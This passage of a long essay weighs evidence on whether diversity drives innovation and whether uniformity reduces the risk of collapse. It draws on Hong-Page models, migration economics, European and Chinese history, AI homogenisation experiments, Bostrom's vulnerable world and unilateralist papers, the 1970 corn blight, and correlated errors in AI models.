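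Haggstrom's other main objection is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Haggstrom thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, though he doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom compares a launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. When asked in the same online discussion whether this ignored the patient's wishes, Bostrom said the patient would presumably make the final decision, and an analysis of the risks could help inform it. But unlike a patient who refuses surgery, someone who votes against launching superintelligence would still face the risk if the majority disagreed.

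## Does diversity produce innovation?

People can differ in how they solve problems, where they were born, what ethnic group they belong to and which government rules them. Evidence that one of these differences leads to innovation may not apply to the others. The evidence also varies in quality. It includes computer models, comparisons of countries, arguments about a few civilisations and, recently, experiments in which some people work with AI and others without it.

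### A random team against a team of the best

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe an imagined organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for a job solving hard problems and can hire either the 20 with the highest scores or 20 at random. Hong and Page give conditions under which the random team does better. They study functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent problems and search for solutions. They distinguish this from identity diversity, which includes differences in ethnicity, culture and training.

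In their simulation, 2,000 possible solutions lie on a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. A problem-solver has three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11. She looks that many places ahead, moves whenever she finds a higher value, and stops when none of her steps leads to an improvement. In a team, the next member continues from where she stopped, and the search ends when nobody can improve on the result. With steps of up to 12 places there are 1,320 possible problem-solvers. Hong and Page ranked them all, then compared a team of the best with a random team. These are their averages over 50 trials:

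| Team size and longest possible step | Score of the best | Score of the random team | Diversity of the best | Diversity of the random team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 members, 12 places | 92.6 | 94.5 | 71% | 91% |
| 20 members, 12 places | 93.8 | 94.7 | 75% | 91% |
| 10 members, 20 places | 93.5 | 96.1 | 74% | 94% |

The measure of diversity was the number of positions at which two members' lists of steps differed. The best problem-solvers tended to have similar lists, so they got stuck in the same places.

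Choosing at random also lowered the group's average ability very little. In the run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best problem-solver in the pool scored 87.3 working alone and the worst scored 84.3. The ten random members averaged 85.6, only 1.5 points below the ten best. An employer whose applicants range from excellent to incompetent would lose far more ability by choosing at random.

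### What the theorem proves

Hong and Page also prove a theorem. It covers a finite set of solutions, of which exactly one is the best. Each problem-solver turns any starting solution into a stopping point that is at least as good, and stays there if she starts from it. They make three further assumptions:

- No problem-solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one problem-solver moves on from it.
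- One problem-solver has a higher average result than all the others.

The organisation draws problem-solvers independently from this pool, so it can draw the same one many times. By the theorem, with probability one, there are numbers N₁ and N, with N₁ no larger than N, such that a team of N₁ randomly drawn problem-solvers does better than a team of the N₁ best from N draws.

A pool of two problem-solvers, A and B, and four solutions worth 40, 60, 80 and 100 is enough to show how this works:

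| Starting value | A alone | B alone | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| 60 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 90 | 75 | 100 |

A is better than B, so if the organisation draws enough times and keeps only the best, it gets a team of copies of A. They all get stuck at 80, and the team averages 90. A large random team almost certainly includes both A and B, and a team with both always reaches 100.

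### Thompson's criticism and the replies

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) reports that people have cited the result in support of changes to university admissions, medical research and democratic government, and in a brief to the US Supreme Court. Page wrote in 2007 that the claim was true in the same way as 1 + 1 = 2.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem was wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The error concerns solutions that tie in value. One problem-solver might move from the first solution to the second and another might move back, so both solutions satisfy the second assumption although nobody has improved on either. Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, and Grim and colleagues consider this part of the criticism easy to deal with.

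Her charge of triviality is harder to answer. She imagines choosing among six problem-solvers by rolling a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly include all six (the chance of missing any is about 1 in 1,500), who by assumption find the best solution together. In 10,000 rolls, the best problem-solver will come up far more than fifty times, so the best fifty are all copies of one individual, who by assumption sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares all six with just one of them. An employer can't hire fifty people from six applicants, and ten human painters, unlike ten copies of an algorithm, would divide the walls among themselves.

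Hong and Page had already noted that the identical copies came from simplifying the proof, and that in a more general version the best performers are similar but not necessarily identical. Kuehn replied to Thompson in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017). He thought that she misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics and that her objections, apart from what she wrote about randomness, were mostly wrong, misleading or irrelevant.

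Thompson repeated the simulation and confirmed that random teams beat teams of the best individual problem solvers. She then built teams with the highest possible diversity score, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random teams. She concluded that the benefit came from randomness, a well-known aid to computer searches, and not from diversity. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, defends the original explanation and argues that the dispute shows why clearer measures of diversity are needed.

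Thompson's own figures support Singer on this point. The lists she prints for one of her runs show that the ten best problem-solvers used only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths, while a random team used 19. Their total diversity scores were much closer, at 120 and 131 out of a possible 135. The score treats the lists 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different, although they contain the same steps. A team of ten could therefore get the highest possible score with only 10 step lengths, whereas a random team uses about 16 on average.

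### When ability wins

Grim and colleagues ran the original simulation on 1,000 random landscapes, and a random team of nine beat the nine best problem-solvers on 97.6 per cent of them. They nevertheless reject the conclusion that diverse groups beat experts, because the best problem-solvers were more lucky than skilled. The values around the circle are random, so success on one landscape doesn't predict success on another. On their first landscape, all nine of the best used steps of 4 and 12, but on the next two, none of the best used either. A real expert on the fuel efficiency of this year's cars, by contrast, should also be good at judging next year's.

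Grim and colleagues modelled expertise by making neighbouring solutions similar in value, so that a method that worked on one problem would tend to work on similar ones. In these smoother landscapes, groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups. The result also depended on how members worked together and how many methods were available to them.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) goes further and presents an opposite theorem, "ability trumps diversity", based on assumptions it defends as a fairer comparison. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* accepts that diversity may sometimes beat ability but concludes that Hong and Page's models can't reliably show if or when it does. A narrower claim survives the dispute, which is that the best team isn't always made up of the best individuals, especially when the best all think alike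 and nobody's skill carries over from one problem to the next. This claim applies better to research at the edge of knowledge than to routine surgery.

The models also assume that members understand each other and cooperate without difficulty. Hong and Page warn that teams with diverse identities often have more conflict, poorer communication and less trust, so anyone who applies the result to such teams has to account for these problems.

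### Birthplaces and national income

Economists have looked for the effects of diversity in whole countries. In *Birthplace Diversity and Economic Prosperity*, Alesina, Harnoss and Rapoport (2013) measured a country's diversity as the probability that two randomly chosen residents were born in different countries. They expected people who grew up in different school systems and societies to have complementary skills.

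This probability mostly reflects the number of immigrants, not their variety. If immigrants make up a share f of the population and d is the probability that two immigrants come from different countries, the probability for the whole population is

2f(1 − f) + f²d.

When immigrants make up 10 per cent of the population, the probability that two randomly chosen residents were born in different countries is 0.180 if the immigrants all come from one country and 0.189 if they come equally from ten. Because this measure barely changes with the number of origin countries, Alesina and colleagues measured the immigrant share and the diversity among immigrants separately, for workers with and without a college education. Their main analysis covers 93 countries in 1990 and 2000 and controls for education, political institutions, trade, geography and other kinds of diversity.

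Alesina and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity (d) among college-educated immigrants was associated with long-run income 1.2 to 1.5 times as high. The version published in 2016 puts the income difference at about 25 per cent. A one-standard-deviation increase in d is large, equivalent to moving from the 40th to the 95th percentile of countries. Diversity among less educated immigrants had no robust link with income. The relationship was stronger in rich countries and not significant in poor ones.

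A rich country may attract skilled people from everywhere. To account for this, Alesina and colleagues predicted each country's immigration from its geographical and cultural ties with other countries, then used the predictions in place of the actual figures. Diversity was still associated with prosperity. This makes it less likely that prosperity explains the diversity, but a country's location can affect its income in other ways, and controls for trade and geography may not capture all of them.

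Patents measure innovation more directly than income does. Researchers who examined patents found that moving from the 50th to the 75th percentile in the diversity of skilled immigrants raised patents per person by about 2.3 percentage points. They describe this as suggestive evidence.

Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems, because the places share a language and national laws. In the United States, a 10 per cent rise in the diversity of highly skilled immigrants raises GDP per person by about 6 per cent. The diversity of low-skilled immigrants again has no significant effect. The gains are largest when immigrants come from countries that are either economically or culturally distant, but not both, and when they had some of their schooling abroad and went to college in the United States. New perspectives seem to be most useful when the people who have them can also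 explain them to colleagues.

### Surnames and inventors

*How Cultural Diversity Drives Innovation* (Posch, Schulz and Henrich, 2026) provides the strongest historical evidence on invention itself. It combines patents with the surnames of people in US counties between 1850 and 1940. Immigration from different countries rose and fell, and local conditions made some counties more attractive to the people arriving at a given time. This changed the mix of surnames in ways that had little to do with how inventive a county already was. Where surname diversity rose, so did the number and quality of patents. Individual inventors also produced more, so talented newcomers don't explain the whole increase.

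An earlier draft, *How Social Structure Drives Innovation* (2024), suggests that surname diversity brought people with different skills and perspectives into contact. Surnames measure those differences only indirectly. A county where most people belong to a few large families has low surname diversity, and a newcomer from the next county can raise it as much as one from Norway. Part of the effect might therefore come from weaker family ties and more dealings with strangers. In either case, the benefit seems to depend on contact, not just on who lives nearby.

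*Ethnic integration and the value of innovation* (2026) looks at contact more directly. It compares how often inventors at 890 listed US companies worked with people from other ethnic groups and how often they worked within their own between 1990 and 2015. Companies with more collaboration across groups had more valuable patents, judging by how their share prices moved when the patents were granted. Share prices reflect what investors expect a patent to earn, which may be quite different from its benefit to society. Well-run companies might also be better at both integrating staff and inventing.

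### Costs in trust and coordination

Ethnic diversity, as distinct from diversity of birthplace, is associated with slightly lower trust. Across 87 studies, the correlation is about −0.03 after adjusting for other factors, so ethnic diversity accounts for less than 1 per cent of the differences in trust between places. The link is strongest for trust in neighbours, and almost three times as strong across neighbourhoods as across countries. The average loss of trust is therefore real but small, at least as far as surveys can measure it.

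Diversity may do greater harm in other ways. Alesina and colleagues review earlier studies that found slower economic growth in ethnically and linguistically divided countries, except perhaps very rich ones. They also cite evidence that variety in skills raised productivity in Danish companies, while variety in ethnicity and age lowered it. The harm from ethnic variety was smaller in companies that did more research. Among US airlines, varied management teams reacted more slowly to competitors but won higher market shares and profits.

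These findings are compatible with the benefits of birthplace diversity. Across countries, ethnic diversity and the birthplace diversity of immigrants are almost unrelated, because many African countries have numerous ethnic groups but few immigrants from distant places, while many rich countries are the opposite. A government seeking more innovation would learn little from a single figure for "diversity", since variety in skills, origins and ethnicity can each affect the same workplace differently.

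### Divided Europe and united China

Modern versions of John Stuart Mill's contrast between a varied Europe and a uniform China have much better evidence. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that Europe's later growth depended on the fall of the Roman Empire and the failure of every later attempt to build a similar empire. Rival states had to compete for soldiers, taxes and talent. A merchant or thinker persecuted by one ruler could often move to another's territory, and no authority could stop a new idea across Europe. China also broke apart several times, but it repeatedly reunited.

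Historians often use exploration to illustrate how a politically divided system gives a rejected idea several chances. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage but eventually won the support of the Spanish monarchs. In China, the Ming court sent great fleets across the Indian Ocean in the early fifteenth century and then stopped, and its admirals had no rival Chinese court to turn to. Division also helps bad ideas survive rejection, and Columbus's own plan relied on a serious underestimate of the distance to Asia.

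Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, explain why China and Europe developed differently. China faced one severe threat, from steppe nomads to its north, and a single large state was well suited to resisting it. Europe faced smaller threats from several directions, which a distant central government would have handled poorly. In their model, unity allowed China to have lower taxes and faster population growth in peacetime, but also left it more exposed to occasional disasters. They test this against evidence on wars, taxes, capital cities and population. Their account supports the claim that geography helped to keep Europe divided, but it doesn't by itself show that division made Europeans more inventive.

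If Europe had only been politically divided, ideas would also have spread slowly. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, in *A Culture of Growth* (2016), stresses that European scholars wrote to each other across borders and read the same books, so inventors in one state could build on discoveries from another. This made Europe much like the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's virus experiment.

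Division led to frequent war. The Thirty Years' War (1618–48) alone killed about a fifth of the population of the German lands, and perhaps more. War also makes Europe's success difficult to interpret. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth argue in *Gifts of Mars* (2013) that war helped raise European incomes before industrialisation partly because it killed so many people, directly and through disease, leaving more land for each survivor. Income per person can therefore rise in a divided region without any invention. Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), links constant rivalry between rulers to rapid improvement in gunpowder weapons. These were innovations, but they would not score well on a welfare metric.

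Unity didn't guarantee peace either. The Taiping rebellion of 1850–64 killed 20 million people or more in China, so a fair comparison would have to weigh Europe's many wars against China's rarer but enormous ones.

The main difficulty with the thesis is that there are few cases to test it on. If political division made no difference and Europe and China were equally likely to industrialise first, divided Europe would still have come first half the time. Other cases weaken the pattern. India was divided among rival states for long periods without industrialising first, and inventors in Song China (960–1279) produced movable type and early gunpowder weapons when most of the country had a single government. A defender can answer that the Song had powerful rivals to the north, or that India lacked some other condition, but each such answer leaves one fewer case for testing the thesis. Europe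 had also been divided for over a thousand years before it industrialised, so even if division was necessary, something else must explain the timing.

### Better stories that are more alike

Experiments with AI come closer to a controlled test, because researchers can randomly assign who uses it and then measure the quality of each piece of work and the variety of the whole collection. Diversity here means variety in what people produce rather than in who they are, and homogenisation means a fall in that variety.

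In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had been offered help. Access to five ideas raised ratings for novelty by about 8 per cent and for usefulness (roughly, how suitable the story was for readers and publishers) by 9 per cent. Less creative writers gained the most.

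Doshi and Hauser compared the stories using a program that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Stories by people with access to AI ideas were around 10 per cent more similar to each other than stories by people working alone. Each writer had a reason to use the AI, even though its use made the collection less varied.

The stories could be both more novel and more alike because the raters judged each one against what they expected of such stories, not against the other stories the AI had helped to write. Suppose ten people each have a different ordinary idea, and an AI gives them all the same unusual one to use instead. A rater who reads only one story will find it fresh, even though the number of ideas has fallen from ten to one.

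Later work supports the result for brainstorming. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that ideas from ChatGPT users were less varied in most comparisons. There is also some evidence that the effect lasts. *When ChatGPT is gone* (Qinghan Liu and colleagues, 2024) followed 61 students over seven days of creative tasks and again a month later. The students who had used ChatGPT lost their advantage in creativity when they had to work without it, but their ideas remained more alike. The study is small and needs repeating, but if the finding held up, it would mean that people couldn't restore the lost variety just by turning the AI off.

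### Would different models help?

If each AI model had its own habits, people could recover some variety by using several models. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models differ in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,000 real requests that have no single right answer, such as requests for stories or suggestions, and studied more than 70 models. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models also gave strikingly similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver.

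A society in which people use ten AI systems may therefore have much less than ten systems' worth of variety. By the measures described earlier, it would have many kinds of system but only small differences between them. But the study measured what models write by themselves. People reject suggestions, combine them and add their own ideas, so similar suggestions needn't lead to equally similar work.

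The way companies train models is part of the cause. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2024) had people write argumentative essays alone, with the original GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had adjusted using people's ratings of its answers. Only the essays written with InstructGPT were less varied than those written alone. The loss came from the text InstructGPT contributed, and the writers' own sentences were no less varied. Training a model to give answers people rate highly can thus concentrate its output on a few popular kinds of answer, as happens with other objectives that give variety no weight.

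### Experiments without homogenisation

Small changes in how people use AI can remove this homogenising effect. Yun Wan and Yoram Kalman (2025), in *Using Generative AI Personas Increases Collective Diversity in Human Ideation*, repeated the story experiment with ten AI "personas" that had different cultural backgrounds, ways of thinking and tastes in fiction. Ideas from the same persona had an average similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.20 for ideas from different personas. Stories that people wrote using this mix of ideas were as varied as stories written without AI. The homogenisation in the original experiment therefore came at least partly from giving everyone ideas from the same narrow source.

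In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) found that seeing many AI-generated examples made a group's ideas more varied but individual ideas no more creative. More than 800 people in over 40 countries thought of new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, ChatGPT or both, and their own answers could become examples for later participants. Doshi and Hauser had found that AI reduced variety and increased individual creativity. A likely reason for the difference in variety is that participants in this experiment would otherwise have seen other people's ideas, whereas Doshi and Hauser's comparison group worked alone. AI can therefore add variety where people already copy each other and reduce it where they would have thought independently.

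Professional Go players provide a case outside the laboratory. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Minkyu Shin and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. After AI programs began to beat the best humans in 2016, players' decisions improved, and they made more moves that nobody had recorded before. Go has clear rules and an objective winner, so players can find out quickly whether an unfamiliar move is any good. Writers and hospital managers wait longer for such feedback, or never get it.

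### From less variety to less innovation

Even where AI reduces variety, innovation won't necessarily fall. Progress often depends on a few exceptional ideas, so the best result may matter more than the average.

Suppose that unaided writers' stories have an average rating of 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. With AI the average rises to 5.5, but the standard deviation falls to 1 because the stories are more alike. If ratings follow a normal distribution, the best of ten unaided stories will average 7.3, and the best of ten AI-assisted stories 7.0. A publisher who prints everything should prefer the writers to use AI, while one who prints only the best of ten should prefer them not to. If the standard deviation fell only to 1.3, AI would give the better result in both cases. The story experiment found higher average ratings and greater similarity with AI, but that doesn't establish what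 happens to the best work in a large collection.

Evidence from online art suggests that average novelty can fall while the most novel work becomes more novel. *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) analysed over four million works by more than 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Artists who adopted AI image generators produced more work, and viewers were more likely to mark it as a favourite. The subjects of their pictures became less novel on average, but those of their most novel pictures became more so. Measuring only the average would have missed this increase. Artists chose whether to adopt AI, so some of the change may reflect the kind of artist who did.

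The largest study of scientists found a similar pattern, in which individuals gained but the collective range of research narrowed. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Qianyue Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. They used a language model to identify research that relied on AI, including older machine-learning methods as well as recent chatbots. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations and began leading research projects more than a year earlier. But AI-assisted research covered a 4.6 per cent smaller range of topics, and there was 22 per cent less engagement between the later papers that built on it.

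Hao and colleagues suggest that AI draws researchers towards subjects with plenty of data. If so, an ambitious scientist has good reason to choose such a subject even if science as a whole would benefit from more work on neglected ones, as in Acemoglu's model of research on alternative technologies. But scientists weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so those who adopted it may already have been more productive or worked in fields where many people were pursuing the same questions.

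The study also can't show whether a 4.6 per cent smaller range of topics means fewer discoveries. Innovation could increase if scientists had good reason to abandon the missing topics and AI speeds up work on the rest, but if one of those topics would have led to a major new field, the loss could outweigh many additional papers. Citations won't distinguish between these cases for years, and they can never include papers on a subject that nobody took up.

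## Does uniformity make collapse less likely?

Uniform institutions tend to fail in the same way at the same time. But separate institutions can attack each other, or one of them can release something dangerous that the rest would have forbidden. Uniformity makes collapse less likely only if the dangers of separate institutions are larger than the danger of failing together.

### Two calculations

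Suppose the world consists of ten regions, each with a 20 per cent chance of collapsing this century. If the collapses are independent, the chance that all ten regions collapse is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the regions are so alike that they would all collapse together, that chance is 20 per cent. The expected number of collapses is two in both cases, so independence makes no single region safer. It also raises the chance of at least one collapse from 20 to 89 per cent, but it almost guarantees that some regions survive and can help the others rebuild.

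A shock that no region could withstand, such as a large asteroid impact, limits this benefit. If such a shock has a 2 per cent chance of happening, the chance that every region collapses can't fall below about 2 per cent. Going from ten regions to twenty would cut the chance that all of them collapse independently to one in a hundred trillion, but the overall chance that every region collapses would barely change.

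Suppose that any one of ten regions can destroy all the others, perhaps with an engineered virus, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so this century. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. If a single authority controlled every such weapon and had the same 1 per cent chance of using it, the risk would be 1 per cent.

The real world may face all three dangers at once. The table combines them, assuming that they are independent of each other.

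| Number of regions | Chance that all collapse separately | Chance that one destroys all | Total, with the 2% shared shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0% | 22.4% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.0% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 5.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 4.9% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 9.6% | 11.4% |

With these invented figures, three regions are safest. If each region had only a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying the others, five would be safest, with a total risk of 2.5 per cent. Nobody can measure that chance to within a factor of ten, and it may depend on the number of regions. Rivals might deter each other, or they might race to build the weapons. The competition that some historians credit with making Europe inventive also improved its guns.

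### Inventions that anyone could misuse

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. That difficulty was a lucky fact of physics, not the result of careful policy.

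His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- There is no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
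- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than 50 per cent lasting over a decade.

Cheap weapons are only one way this could happen. A new technology might give an advantage to whichever state attacks first, or let billions of people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming. Better coordination could prevent all of these, but not an accident with a technology whose danger nobody had noticed, because even a united world would choose to use it.

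Bostrom doubts that making people more alike would help much against cheap weapons, even though varied motives are part of the problem. If one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, a world of eight billion has about 8,000 such people. Halving their number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because for some weapons a single user would be enough to cause collapse.

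He therefore considers much stronger policing and global governance. In his most extreme example, everyone wears cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He estimates that at $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true, and he leaves open whether such measures would be worthwhile overall. He also accepts that a world government would create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology took hold in it, that government might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better system.

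Even if the hypothesis is true, it supports uniformity only in a narrow area. It supports giving an authority the power to stop acts that a very large majority condemns, and to settle disputes between states that could otherwise devastate civilisation. That authority could inspect every virus laboratory and leave hospitals, schools and customs alone. The danger is that it might start to control those too. Bostrom adds that people who know they are always being recorded may become more conventional even if no one orders them to.

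*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that some technologies reduce the danger from others, so global surveillance isn't the only remedy. Bostrom partly agrees, since he recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. But he worries that, for some weapons, protection may remain much harder than destruction. The disagreement is partly about future inventions, so present evidence can't settle it.

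### When one person can decide for everyone

Well-meaning actors can also do great harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. If each member acts on her own estimate of whether the step would do good, the most optimistic member decides for all of them. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't, but his decision alone was enough to cause great harm.

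Let V be the true value of the step, which is negative if the step is harmful. Each of N people estimates V with a random error, and F is the cumulative distribution of these errors. The chance that at least one person mistakes a harmful step for a beneficial one is

1 − F(−V)^N.

If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone makes the mistake 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50 per cent with four people and 82 per cent with ten. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. With these figures, the chance that at least one would go ahead is 97 per cent.

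"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that group members share their information, allow for the possibility that they are the most optimistic, or defer to an institution or a vote. If five people each have an independent 16 per cent chance of wrongly favouring a harmful step, and any of them can act alone, the step goes ahead 58 per cent of the time. A majority vote reduces this to 3 per cent. If all five rely on the same adviser and so make the same mistakes, the step goes ahead 16 per cent of the time with or without a vote. Shared opinions therefore reduce the risk when people act alone, but increase it when they vote.

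The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If the step is beneficial (V = +1) and any of the five can block it, at least one will do so 58 per cent of the time. A world that required unanimous consent for every new practice would block many good ones.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support a general rule of deferring to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. Without a count of cases, including the forgotten ones, neither side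 can establish whether acting alone has done more good than harm.

The unilateralist's curse arises only when one actor's choice affects everyone. A hospital that tries a new stroke treatment on its own patients doesn't impose it on other hospitals, so the curse is no reason to stop the hospital.

### The corn blight of 1970

A crop disease provides a well-documented example of the danger of uniformity. Companies produce hybrid maize seed by crossing two lines, and they must stop one line from fertilising itself. Workers used to do this by pulling off the tassels, which carry the male flowers. Companies later replaced most of this work with Texas cytoplasm, an inherited trait that stops plants from producing fertile pollen. By 1970, roughly 85 per cent of US maize carried it.

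That year a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight produced a toxin that was especially harmful to plants with Texas cytoplasm. The strain spread from the southern states through the Midwest in one growing season. Farmers lost about 15 per cent of the national crop, a loss of around $1 billion at the time, and some southern farms lost more than half of theirs. The average US yield fell from about 86 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72 in 1970.

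Farmers had planted many hybrids, so the crop would have looked diverse by a count of varieties. But most of the hybrids shared the trait that made them susceptible to the fungus, and few analysts would have thought to include that trait in a diversity index before the outbreak. In *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972), a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences warned that other major crops were also dangerously uniform.

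The average yield recovered to about 88 bushels in 1971. Better weather helped, and seed companies still had lines without Texas cytoplasm, so they could go back to removing tassels. The blight was therefore an expensive shared failure, but far from a collapse. It also doesn't prove that using Texas cytoplasm was a mistake. If such a loss came once every 15 years, it would average 1 per cent of the crop a year, and the savings in labour might be worth more than that. The recovery suggests that alternatives are worth keeping in storage even when nobody wants to plant them.

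### Institutions that use similar AI models

Banks, hospitals or governments that rely on similar AI models could share a hidden weakness in the same way. Suppose ten banks use one model, which has a 5 per cent chance of misjudging a new kind of financial crisis. Then there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten get it wrong. If five banks switch to a second, independent model that is just as accurate, the chance that all ten get it wrong falls to 0.25 per cent. But if the second model fails in half of the cases where the first one does, that chance falls only to 2.5 per cent.

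There is evidence that different models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared models' answers to test questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The errors of larger and more accurate models were especially correlated, even when the models came from different companies. This fits the finding in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models give similar answers to open-ended requests. Neither result measures how often banks or hospitals would fail together, since they also have staff, rules and other sources of information.

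Ordinary software has already caused a failure of this type. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks on the same day. This was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, and most affected organisations recovered within days.

A shared model may also be more accurate than anything a single bank could build, and one correction can repair it everywhere. If ten banks used separate models, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, the expected number of failures would be 1, compared with 0.5 if they shared a model with a 5 per cent chance of failing at all ten. The shared model would still be the worse choice if ten simultaneous failures did far more than ten times the harm of one, as they might in a banking crisis, when each bank's failure weakens the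 others.

Institutions can also keep some variety internally. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) lists "requisite variety", roughly a system's capacity to deal with whatever disturbs it, among the conditions for staying in control. Even if every bank used the same model, employees who can still assess a loan without it would add to that capacity.

### A lasting regime with no outside rival

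A collapse metric can also give a high score to a terrible future. A brutal world government that lasted a thousand years without losing most of its population or capacities would get a perfect score.

The economist Bryan Caplan discusses this danger in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In extracts on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were short-lived. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

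Caplan's answer depends on succession. To last, a totalitarian regime needs new leaders who are as committed as the old ones. A regime with freer rivals must let its future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what they learn may weaken their commitment. A world government would have no rivals, so it would avoid this problem. Caplan therefore considers movement towards world government the main political danger, and he considers anything that helps to solve the succession problem the main technological danger. Life extension could be such a technology, because a dictator who lived for 1,400 years, the average after a successful launch in Bostrom's life-years model, would rarely need a successor.

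In a later Econlib post (2008), he estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, and admits that this involves guesswork. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people who disliked a world government's policies would have nowhere else to go.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the risk at much less than 5 per cent, because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. One of Caplan's readers on Econlib objected that dictators often justify their power by pointing to a foreign enemy, which a world government wouldn't have. But a dictator might find an enemy at home instead, as Stalin often did. There are only a few totalitarian states to study, and all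 of them had rivals, so nobody can say with confidence how one would develop without them.

Leaving out such regimes can reverse a comparison. In the example of ten armed regions, the single authority reduced the risk of destruction by 8.6 percentage points. If permanent tyranny were half as bad as destruction, the authority would lose this advantage if it made permanent tyranny about 17 percentage points more likely. The authority would still score better on a collapse metric, however likely tyranny became, because the metric gives tyranny a weight of zero.

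### Hanson's cultural drift

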